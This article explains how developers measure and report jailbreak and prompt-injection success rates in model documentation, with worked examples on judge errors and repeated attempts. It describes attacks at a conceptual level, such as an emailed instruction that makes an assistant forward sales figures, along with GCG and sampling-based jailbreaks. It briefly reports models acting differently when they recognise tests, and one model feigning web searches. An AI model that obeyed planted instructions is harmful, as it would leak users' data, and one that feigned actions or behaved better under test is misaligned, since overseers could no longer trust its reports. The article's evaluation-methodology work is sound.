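# Reporting jailbreak and prompt-injection success rates in model documentation

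## Model cards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A model card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes the model's purpose, testing and limitations. The large AI companies now publish a much longer version, the system card, with their new models. System cards for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, commonly include a section on attacks. The main figure in that section is the percentage of the time that a person or program playing the attacker got the model to misbehave. The conclusions a reader can draw from that percentage depend heavily on how the developer ran the test.

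### From model card to system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by researchers mostly at Google and presented in January 2019, introduced the model card format. It starts from a comparison with electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions, a custom that machine learning lacked. Companies had deployed face recognition systems that made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and outsiders discovered this only afterwards.

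"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one to two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It put the most emphasis on breaking results down by group. Its two sample cards covered a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, each with one narrow task. The paper was mostly concerned with accidental failures, and none of the nine headings covers deliberate attempts to make a model fail.

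Model cards became popular. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers about 32,000 of them and reports that having a card had a moderate effect on a model's downloads.

Today's system cards can be long, and some are updated after publication. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists sections up to page 193. The chapters cover weapons-related and cyber risks, harmful requests, the model's conduct and its welfare, followed by some forty pages of capability benchmarks. Prompt injection, one of the attacks defined below, takes up about seven pages, with separate results for coding, computer use and browser use. Each of these is a surface, a kind of product or tool through which an attacker reaches the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a web page with a change log. OpenAI published it on 9 July and added results from a new automated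 attacker on 3 August. Anyone who quotes a figure from such a card should therefore also give the date.

### Who reads the safety section

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for model cards, from machine-learning practitioners to the people a model's output affects. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than they serve the people affected. Attack success rates probably have the same problem, because they mean little to a reader who does not know how the testing works.

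Deployers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have the most immediate use for the figures. A firm planning an email assistant has to decide whether the model may read the whole inbox and whether it may send mail without asking. David C advised in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions. A published injection rate is one of the few clues a deployer has to the size of that risk.

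Regulators use the same pages to decide whether a developer has complied with the law. Anthropic says it must satisfy several regimes, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Researchers use the published rates as a baseline. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares a new attack with the standard jailbreaks reported in OpenAI's model cards. The standard jailbreaks had success rates of at most 4 percent on the six models studied, while the new attack's rates ranged from 17 percent to more than 80 percent. The two sets of figures come from different testers, so differences other than the attack may account for part of the gap.

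Finally, journalists and commentators use the cards to check what a company claims at a launch. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wanted to know how it would resist prompt injection. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his blog, Willison (2025) complained that the launch announcement mostly referred readers to a July system card that OpenAI had written for an earlier feature.

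### Three attacks on an email assistant

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a large language model for its staff. The company writes a system message, a set of standing instructions that tells the model to deal only with work mail and to keep the instructions confidential. Employees type requests, and the assistant can search the inbox and read and send messages.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help its developer's policy forbids. For example, an employee asks an assistant for a letter that would trick pensioners into giving up their bank details. The model refuses, and the employee tries other approaches until it complies. The attacker is the user, and the attack is in the user's own message. The victims are the pensioners, who have no part in the conversation.

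In direct prompt injection, another employee types a message meant to make the assistant ignore the company's standing instructions, perhaps so that it will reveal them or help with private errands. The attacker and the channel are the same as in a jailbreak, but the victim is the company that runs the assistant, and the request itself may be harmless. A model that helps with a private errand breaks its operator's rules without violating any policy on dangerous content.

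In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in content that a model reads while working for a user. For example, an outsider might send an employee an email containing an instruction for the employee's AI assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the email and, if the attack works, sends the figures. The attacker never uses the assistant directly, and could also plant the instruction in a web page, a shared file or the result of a software tool. The victims are the company whose figures have leaked and the employee, who has done nothing unusual and may never notice.

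Developers try to stop all of these attacks by training the model and by putting safeguards around it. One kind of safeguard is a classifier, a program that flags inputs or outputs that look dangerous. Another is a rule that blocks certain actions until the user confirms them. Whether safeguards were on during a test can greatly affect the results. Anthropic includes them in its evaluations unless it states otherwise, whereas OpenAI ran its jailbreak test without the full set that protects its products.

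### Where the terms come from, and how usage differs

Willison (2022) coined the term prompt injection on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate text that contained an instruction, and followed the instruction instead. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a command into a form field meant for a name or password and the database executes it. In his main case, the untrusted text came from the application's user, so the term originally meant something close to what is now called direct injection.

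Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the prompt. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They noted that an attacker could wait for the model to retrieve a poisoned web page or send the instruction by email.

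The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" have never had settled definitions. Willison argued in a March 2024 post that jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues had earlier used "prompt injection" more loosely, to include users who get around content restrictions. Ye and colleagues take a middle position, counting a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's message imitates a source with more authority.

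OpenAI defines prompt injection by the priority of messages. According to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI's new instruction hierarchy could make AI models harder to fool*, the developer's system message has the highest priority, followed by the user's message, then text from searches and outside tools. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes direct injection as a user's attempt to bypass constraints that higher-priority messages impose. In indirect injection, the attempt comes from third-party tools, which have the lowest priority.

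Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Willison pointed out that many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system message, so a single user message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection. Two developers could then report the same attack in different tables. But Willison also explained why it is a mistake to treat the categories as interchangeable. A filter that has learned to recognise jailbreaks may well let through the email about the sales figures, because forwarding a document is an ordinary request and only its origin makes it an attack. A low jailbreak success rate is therefore weak evidence that a system resists prompt injection.

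### Why data can pass for instructions

A language model has no firm way to tell a company's instructions from text written by a stranger. When an employee asks for a summary of their emails, the application combines the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the emails into one long sequence, with labels that mark where each part came from. The model processes the whole sequence, including the labels, as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Training can make the model more inclined to obey text under one label than under another, but nothing in the way the model works guarantees that it will.

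David C contrasted this with databases, where programmers solved the problem by passing the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. He sees no equivalent for language models and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

The confusion can occur without an attacker. In June 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of a program he had written. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the voice of a witty gerbil. The search had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that asked for that voice, and the model followed the prompt as an instruction.

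Ye and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to detect which label a piece of text carried. They used identical text under every label so that the probes would learn only the label. They then put text that sounded like a user under the label for tool output. If the models' internal activity followed the labels, the probes should have put the probability of user text near zero. In three of the models, the probes put it between 79 and 88 percent. Real attacks also succeeded more often when the same measure showed more confusion about the text's source. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent at the lowest level of confusion to 70 percent at the highest.

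Training helps models resist attacks. OpenAI published scores for its small model GPT-5 Mini and for a version trained to follow the order of priority among instructions more reliably. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user instructions, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer instructions. Such gains make successful attacks rarer without ruling them out, so a developer can report how often attacks succeed but can't guarantee that none will.

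### Finding failures and counting them

Developers learn about these weaknesses through red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that red teaming was traditionally used to gather qualitative information on a system's weak points, but developers and researchers increasingly use it to produce numbers. Qualitative findings and numerical results need different supporting evidence.

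When the aim is to find flaws, one successful attack is enough. If a single planted email makes the assistant forward the sales figures, the developer can start on a fix. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests rather than one. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, mitigates it and tests again. This work produces a list of flaws. Its length depends on how hard people searched, and a deployer cannot use it to determine how often an attack will succeed.

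A claim about frequency needs a defined set of tries and a judge, the person, model or program that decides whether each try succeeded. The judge's task can be less obvious than it sounds. If the assistant drafts the message with the sales figures but stops before sending it, somebody has to have settled beforehand whether that counts. With the verdicts in hand, the simplest form of the attack success rate is a division:

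attack success rate = successful tries ÷ all tries

If testers make 500 tries with planted emails and the assistant forwards the figures in 10 of them, the rate is 10 ÷ 500, or 2 percent.

Developers often use the same tools to find new attacks and to measure resistance to them. OpenAI built GPT-Red, the automated attacker it added to its card in August, to keep finding new strategies, and then used it to measure how well the GPT-5.6 models resist. It divided the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the model under attack, so a lower figure is better. The same chapter reports jailbreak results as a defender success rate, where higher is better. The choice of denominator matters even more than the direction of the scale, because a tester who counts email scenarios instead of queries, and lets the attacker try each scenario several times, can get a much higher attack success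 rate from the same results.

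## What an attack success rate measures

In the email example, the testers' 2 percent describes 500 particular tries, but a firm considering the assistant cares about planted emails that nobody has written yet. The firm can use the 2 percent only as an estimate of some wider quantity, and no one can judge the estimate until someone defines that quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published studies often leave it undefined, and that many comparisons between attack success rates therefore have no sound basis.

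### The quantity behind the rate

Their analogy is a clinical trial. Suppose that 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 percent of those on standard care. These figures are indisputable as a description of the people in the trial. Concluding that the treatment would help other patients is an inference from a sample to a population, which requires at least a statistical test. Calling the treatment better also involves a value judgement, since survival may not settle the matter if the side effects are severe or few people can afford the drug. Someone who calls one model safer than another because its attack success rate is lower makes both the inference and the judgement, usually without mentioning either.

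Statisticians use the word estimand for the quantity in the world that a measurement aims to estimate. In the trial, it is the three-year survival rate among all the patients who might receive the treatment. For attacks on a model, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles what responses count as misbehaviour
- a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often they want it
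- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's resources and whether the attacker can practise on the target or only on some other model

For the email assistant, the criterion might be that confidential material reaches an outside address. The goals might range from stealing sales figures to stealing passwords, and the conditions might allow the attacker to send one email without seeing the assistant's reply. Once these are fixed, along with a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal, an attack has a definite probability of success. A test can only approximate that probability, because it uses a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals and a judge in place of the criterion.

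On this account, two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement however many patients it enrolled. Attack studies make the same kind of mistake when they allow one method hundreds of attempts at each goal and another method only one. The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate soundly measures its own estimand.

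An attack success rate can be precisely defined and still be meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a criterion that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply this criterion perfectly, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Even on the same test, a new model's rate no longer measures what the old model's did if the developer's training data has absorbed the test prompts since the last release. Comparing categories within one system card is also risky. A model may do worse on hate than on adult content because the testers wrote harder prompts about hate. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts came from real use in their natural proportions, because the two rates would show how often the model fails on the requests people actually make.

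### Whether the goals are harmful

Jailbreak testing rests on the assumption that a model does something wrong when it complies with a test prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this assumption on 160 prompts from a well-known jailbreak study by Junjie Chu and colleagues. The prompts cover 16 categories, with ten prompts each, drawn from the usage policies of companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. When Chu's team sent the prompts without a jailbreak, between 31 and 52 percent succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories, 80 to 94 percent did. Rates this high suggest either that the models were remarkably unsafe or that many of the prompts were harmless.

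The prompts support the second explanation. Some in the adult content category are requests for tips on using dating apps or questions about how subscriptions on adult websites work, and answering them doesn't seem to break any policy.

The political activities category is more instructive because the original study drew a conclusion from it. Chu's team reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate for any category, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt and clearly would not have for two. The other seven were borderline.

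The wording of the prompts caused most of the problems. Many prompts ask whether the model can do something but leave out the details it would need to do it. When asked whether it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, Meta's Llama 3 requested more information. When asked for persuasive telephone scripts, it produced a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. It refused the one request that would clearly have broken the policy.

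These verdicts are one team's reading of a policy that forbids "facilitating" campaign work. That word is vague, so another reader might classify several of the borderline prompts differently. But even someone who counted all seven as violations would have to remove a fifth of the category. A jailbreak could therefore score above 80 percent on these prompts while eliciting very little that OpenAI prohibited.

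### How judge errors change the rate

Even with well-chosen prompts, the judge will mislabel some attacks. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it labels as successes.

Let *a* be the true attack success rate. Out of all attempts, a fraction *a* succeed, and the judge recognises TPR × *a* of them. The remaining fraction, 1 − *a*, fail, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − *a*) of those. The rate that the developer should expect to report is the sum:

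expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts on a well-defended model and 200 succeed, so that *a* is 0.2 percent. The judge has a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 0.5 percent. It correctly flags 180 of the 200 successes, but it also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the 99,800 failures, or 499 attempts. The developer therefore reports 679 successes, a rate of about 0.68 percent. This is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes were actually failures.

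A developer who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for *a*:

a = (rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With the figures above, (0.679 − 0.5) ÷ (90 − 0.5) gives 0.002, or 0.2 percent, which is the true rate. But when attacks rarely succeed, a small error in the FPR can greatly change the result. If the developer estimated the FPR at 0.6 percent, the formula would give 0.09 percent, less than half the true rate, and at 0.7 percent the result would be negative. A developer in this position may do better to have people read all 679 flagged responses, which would remove the false alarms but not recover the 20 successes that the judge missed.

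Chouldechova and colleagues derive the equation for the simplest case, with one attempt per goal and a judge whose error rates are the same for all of a system's responses. They then show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system succeed and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each system's responses correctly, but the expected measured success rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76 percent and an FPR of 16 percent on system A, compared with 90 and 30 percent on system B. The judge is therefore more lenient about what counts as a success on B, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. Applying the correction with each system's own error rates gives 0.50 for both.

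The choice of judge can also change which of two real models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a judge based on fixed rules put the success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each model and, where it matters, for each method of attack.

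### People, models and programs as judges

Researchers normally treat human verdicts as the standard for checking other judges, but people are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. In one collection of 400 responses to jailbreaks, three annotators sorted each response into failed, partially successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some apparent errors by automated judges are therefore probably cases on which reasonable people differ.

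Early jailbreak studies used a crude program that counted any response as a success unless it opened with a stock refusal phrase. Most studies now use a language model as the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on that collection and on a second collection of 330 responses, from which its makers had removed outright refusals. The best judge, JADES, had false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent, both far above the 0.5 percent in the worked example.

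The JailbreakBench judge did worse. It classified 85.5 percent of the second collection correctly, but only 64.7 percent of the responses it flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, of which 30 were false alarms, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Its labels would have given a success rate of about 26 percent, when the true rate was 22 percent. The two rates are close only because the false alarms and misses partly cancelled out, which might not happen on another model.

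*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four model judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with the human labels on 88.3 percent of the first collection in Mu's comparison. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, its accuracy on plain harmful requests ranged from 45 percent for one model to 58 percent for another, in a sample where guessing would score 50.

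The choice of responses probably explains much of this gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample included few plain refusals, which any judge should get right. Its result therefore shows how judges handle doubtful cases rather than their general error rate. Mu's figures are also limited, because they come from a single researcher and from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and because JADES was introduced in the same work as one of the two collections. A developer cannot take an error rate from either study and has to check its judge by hand on responses from the model that the system card describes.

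False alarms also inflate the success rates of some attacks more than others. One method that *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps whichever response the judge rates most harmful. With so many responses, the judge is likely to flag a harmless one. On one small model, this method had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in its GPT-5.6 card. It expects noisier jailbreak results at high attacker budgets because the grader, as well as the model, has to withstand every attack.

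Adding judges does not necessarily help. For some harmful behaviours in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were nearly unanimous but still disagreed with the human labels.

When the attacker wants an action rather than a piece of text, a program can sometimes check the outcome directly. To test the email assistant, it could search the outbox for a message sending the sales figures to an outside address. This check doesn't require interpreting the assistant's words, but it would miss figures that leaked by a route its programmer didn't think to check.

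### Partial and useless answers

Many responses fall between a refusal and full compliance. A model may give half of what the attacker asked for, surround its answer with warnings, or provide instructions that would never work. Whether these count as successes depends on the criterion, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful, and these included incomplete answers with heavy caveats. The labellers judged the model's willingness to comply and ignored whether the content was correct, so malicious code that would not run could still count as a successful attack.

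By contrast, StrongREJECT, another judge in Mu's comparison, scores refusals as zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are, since an answer that sounds compliant may contain nothing useful. JADES breaks the request into smaller questions, weights them by importance and scores the response on each. Its designers set cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75 to separate failure, partial success and success. Mu counted partial successes as successes, but a tester who used the higher cut-off would report a lower rate from the same responses.

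A developer who wants to know whether a model's training withstands attacks can reasonably score its willingness to comply. A regulator worried about actual harm will care more about whether the answer would help someone cause it. OpenAI scores jailbreak responses by whether they "meaningfully facilitate harm", which is closer to the regulator's question, but the phrase doesn't specify how much partial help counts as meaningful. Developers can address this in a model card by publishing their scoring rules and separate figures for partial and full compliance.

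### Attack rates and ordinary use

An attack success rate, even when measured perfectly, is the probability that an attack works once someone attempts it, not the probability of a breach in everyday use. If one in every 10,000 emails that the assistant reads contains a planted instruction, and 2 percent of those instructions work, one email in 500,000 will cause a leak. If a determined outsider sends the firm 100 emails with planted instructions in a week, the firm should expect about two leaks, although the attack success rate is still 2 percent.

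*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to estimate, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information already removed by OpenAI, then delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast for the new model. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations to see how close the forecast came.

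The paper also lists GPT-5.4's results on what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Testers chose these prompts for their difficulty, so the results show how prompt selection affects a rate, even though the prompts are not jailbreak attacks.

| Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Violations per 100,000 replies in actual use |
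|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The harassment rate on challenging prompts was about 330 times the rate in use. No fixed ratio converts one column into the other. Sexual content was the most common violation in use but was much less common than harassment and violence on the challenging prompts, and two categories with no failures in the test still produced violations after release. The challenging prompts also predicted changes between models poorly. Where the rate in use had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, compared with 12 of 13 for the simulation.

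Models can also often tell tests from ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of those from real conversations. The conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, not jailbreaks. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a jailbreak test, the published attack success rate will be too low.

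OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some were far worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and this misbehaviour was 21 times as common as the simulation had predicted. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better in most of the categories where the rate had changed substantially.

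Judge errors distort the measured rate more when violations are this rare. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, would violate its harassment policy. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies would add about 10 false violations per 100,000 turns, more than the entire forecast. OpenAI warns in the card that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and are more useful for showing the direction of change.

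The simulation is of limited help to the firm with the email assistant. Williams and colleagues based their ChatGPT forecasts on traffic that excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and successful attacks on a well-defended assistant could easily be rarer than that. OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to red teaming, which can test such rare events by staging them.

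## One attempt and many attempts

Suppose the testers who made 500 attempts on the email assistant had written 50 scenarios, each with its own inbox, task and attacker's goal, and made ten attempts at each. Their ten successes would still be 2 percent of attempts. But they would have succeeded in 20 percent of the scenarios if each success came in a different one, and in only 2 percent if all ten came in the same one.

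### Three denominators

A developer can report such a test in three ways:

- The attempt-level rate is the simple division used so far, successful attempts over all attempts.
- The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It means little unless the developer also gives the number of attempts per scenario.
- Success within k attempts is the probability that an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once. Here the denominator is attackers, each with a budget of k attempts.

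The second and third are closely related. If every scenario gets 200 attempts, the scenario-level rate estimates the chance of success within 200 attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

Labels vary even within one company. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 labels the columns of its coding table "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", while its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 labels them "Attempts" and "Scenarios". The second columns report the same kind of quantity, but the first columns may not. An average over 200 attempts includes later ones, which an adaptive attacker may have improved, while a one-attempt figure measures the success of an attacker who gets only one try.

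### The formula for equal attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2 percent, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and an 87 percent chance within 100.

The formula gives the wrong result when p differs between scenarios and a tester uses the average p. If each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time in all ten scenarios, an attacker breaks each scenario within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If one scenario instead has a success probability of 50 percent and the other nine have zero, the average is still 5 percent. But ten attempts almost certainly break the weak scenario and never break the others, so the average success rate within ten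 attempts is about 10 percent.

Extra attempts add nothing in a scenario that the attacker has already broken or can never break. For a given average success rate per attempt, success within k attempts is therefore highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to a published attempt-level rate p thus gives an upper limit, provided that attempts at the same scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed.

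### Estimating the probability from a test

A tester who has kept the results for each scenario can avoid the problem. Suppose that c of the n attempts at one scenario succeeded. The tester can ask what would have happened if the attacker had made only k of those attempts, chosen at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no success. The estimate is therefore:

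success within k attempts ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If 2 of 20 attempts succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 76 percent. Putting 2 ÷ 20 into the simpler formula gives 65 percent. That formula gives results that are too low on average, while the estimator is right on average. The tester calculates the estimate for each scenario and then averages the results, which preserves the differences between scenarios. The estimator can't give an answer for more attempts than the tester made.

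The estimator also assumes that attempts are interchangeable, but an adaptive attacker writes the 150th message after seeing 149 responses. Ten attempts picked at random from 200 will therefore include some that nobody could have written within the first ten. If the successes come late, the estimator exaggerates what an attacker can do with a small budget. Stopping at the first success causes another problem, because the number of attempts, n, then depends on the results. For adaptive attacks, the tester can instead record the attempt at which each scenario first broke and count the scenarios broken by attempt k. Giving a fresh attacker a budget of exactly k attempts is better still, because an attacker who knows the limit may plan the attempts differently.

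### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and 100 attempts

The security firm Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark from attacks that expert red teamers had refined against leading models, keeping those that worked on several. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7 percent at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63 percent at 100. Anthropic charted both indirect injections alone and all attacks combined, including direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder does not specify which chart it used. In either case, the success rate rises sharply with repeated attempts.

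| Attempts | Published rate | If all scenarios were equally vulnerable | If 63% of scenarios had a 7.5% success rate and the rest zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

At ten attempts, the simple formula's estimate is only slightly too high. At 100, it predicts that attacks will succeed in almost every case, but they failed in more than a third. The last column shows that a very simple mixture of vulnerable and immune scenarios would produce nearly the published figures.

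Other mixtures would fit about as well, but they imply different results for a more persistent attacker. If the cases that held were immune, the curve would stay at 63 percent. If each attempt at them had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the results at 100 attempts would look almost the same, but most of those cases would have broken by 10,000 attempts. Anthropic warned in the card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better than the benchmark suggests.

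### Claude Opus 5 in coding

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published both attempt-level and scenario-level results. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The table below gives results without safeguards. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column shows the result of applying the simple formula to the attempt-level rate.

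| Model and surface | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, coding, without thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 22 |
| Mythos 5, coding, with thinking | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Sonnet 5, coding, with thinking | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
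| Opus 5, computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

In the first row, 0.56 percent of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes, which came from 13 scenarios, almost a third of the total. A reader who saw only the 0.56 percent might think the model nearly immune, and one who applied the formula for 200 attempts would expect twice as many broken scenarios as there were.

The computer-use test had almost the same attempt-level rate, but all of its roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario. Attacks succeeded in about 7.5 percent of attempts on that scenario and in none of the 200 attempts on each of the other 13. The developer can look for what is peculiar to that scenario. The coding failures are rarer in any given scenario but occur in many more of them, so fixing one scenario would make little difference.

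The denominator also affects how large an improvement appears. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, with thinking, the attempt-level rate in coding fell by a factor of more than twelve, while the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. Anthropic's commentary on the coding results gives the attempt-level rates, but the scenario counts appear only in the table. The change reduces the chance of success much more for an attacker who gets one try than for one who can make 200.

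The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes, a safeguard that inspects tool results for planted instructions, the attempt-level rate for Mythos 5 in coding fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably did not make any scenario easier to attack. If about one in 200 attempts on a scenario succeeds, chance determines whether it counts as broken in a particular run.

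An older result shows that scenarios can differ widely in vulnerability even when attacks often succeed. VentureBeat reported that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, with thinking and without safeguards, rose from 17.8 percent on a single attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, practically all would have broken within 50 attempts.

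### The best of 392 responses against one

Extra attempts can make one attack method look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 0.89. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches automatically for text to add to the request, had a rate of 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

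Generation Exploitation got far more attempts than GCG. For each request, GCG refined its added text over 500 steps, and the researchers then took one response from the model. For Generation Exploitation, they took eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. A request that works only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have taken the best result from 392 of the texts GCG produced during its refinement. We can't tell from the published figures which method would have done better in such a test.

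A repeat of the Generation Exploitation experiment used two Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under most settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choice more random when raised.

The higher rates came from a change in how successes were distributed across requests. At higher temperatures, many of the requests that had often worked became less likely to work, while others went from practically no chance of working to a small one. The average barely moved, but small chances add up over 49 responses. A request with a 3 percent chance each time has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore attribute the higher rates to the combination of random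 settings and many retries, rather than to the settings alone.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat received 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. In an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88 percent on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60 percent. The judges in the two experiments were similar but not identical, so the gap between 83 and 88 percent means little.

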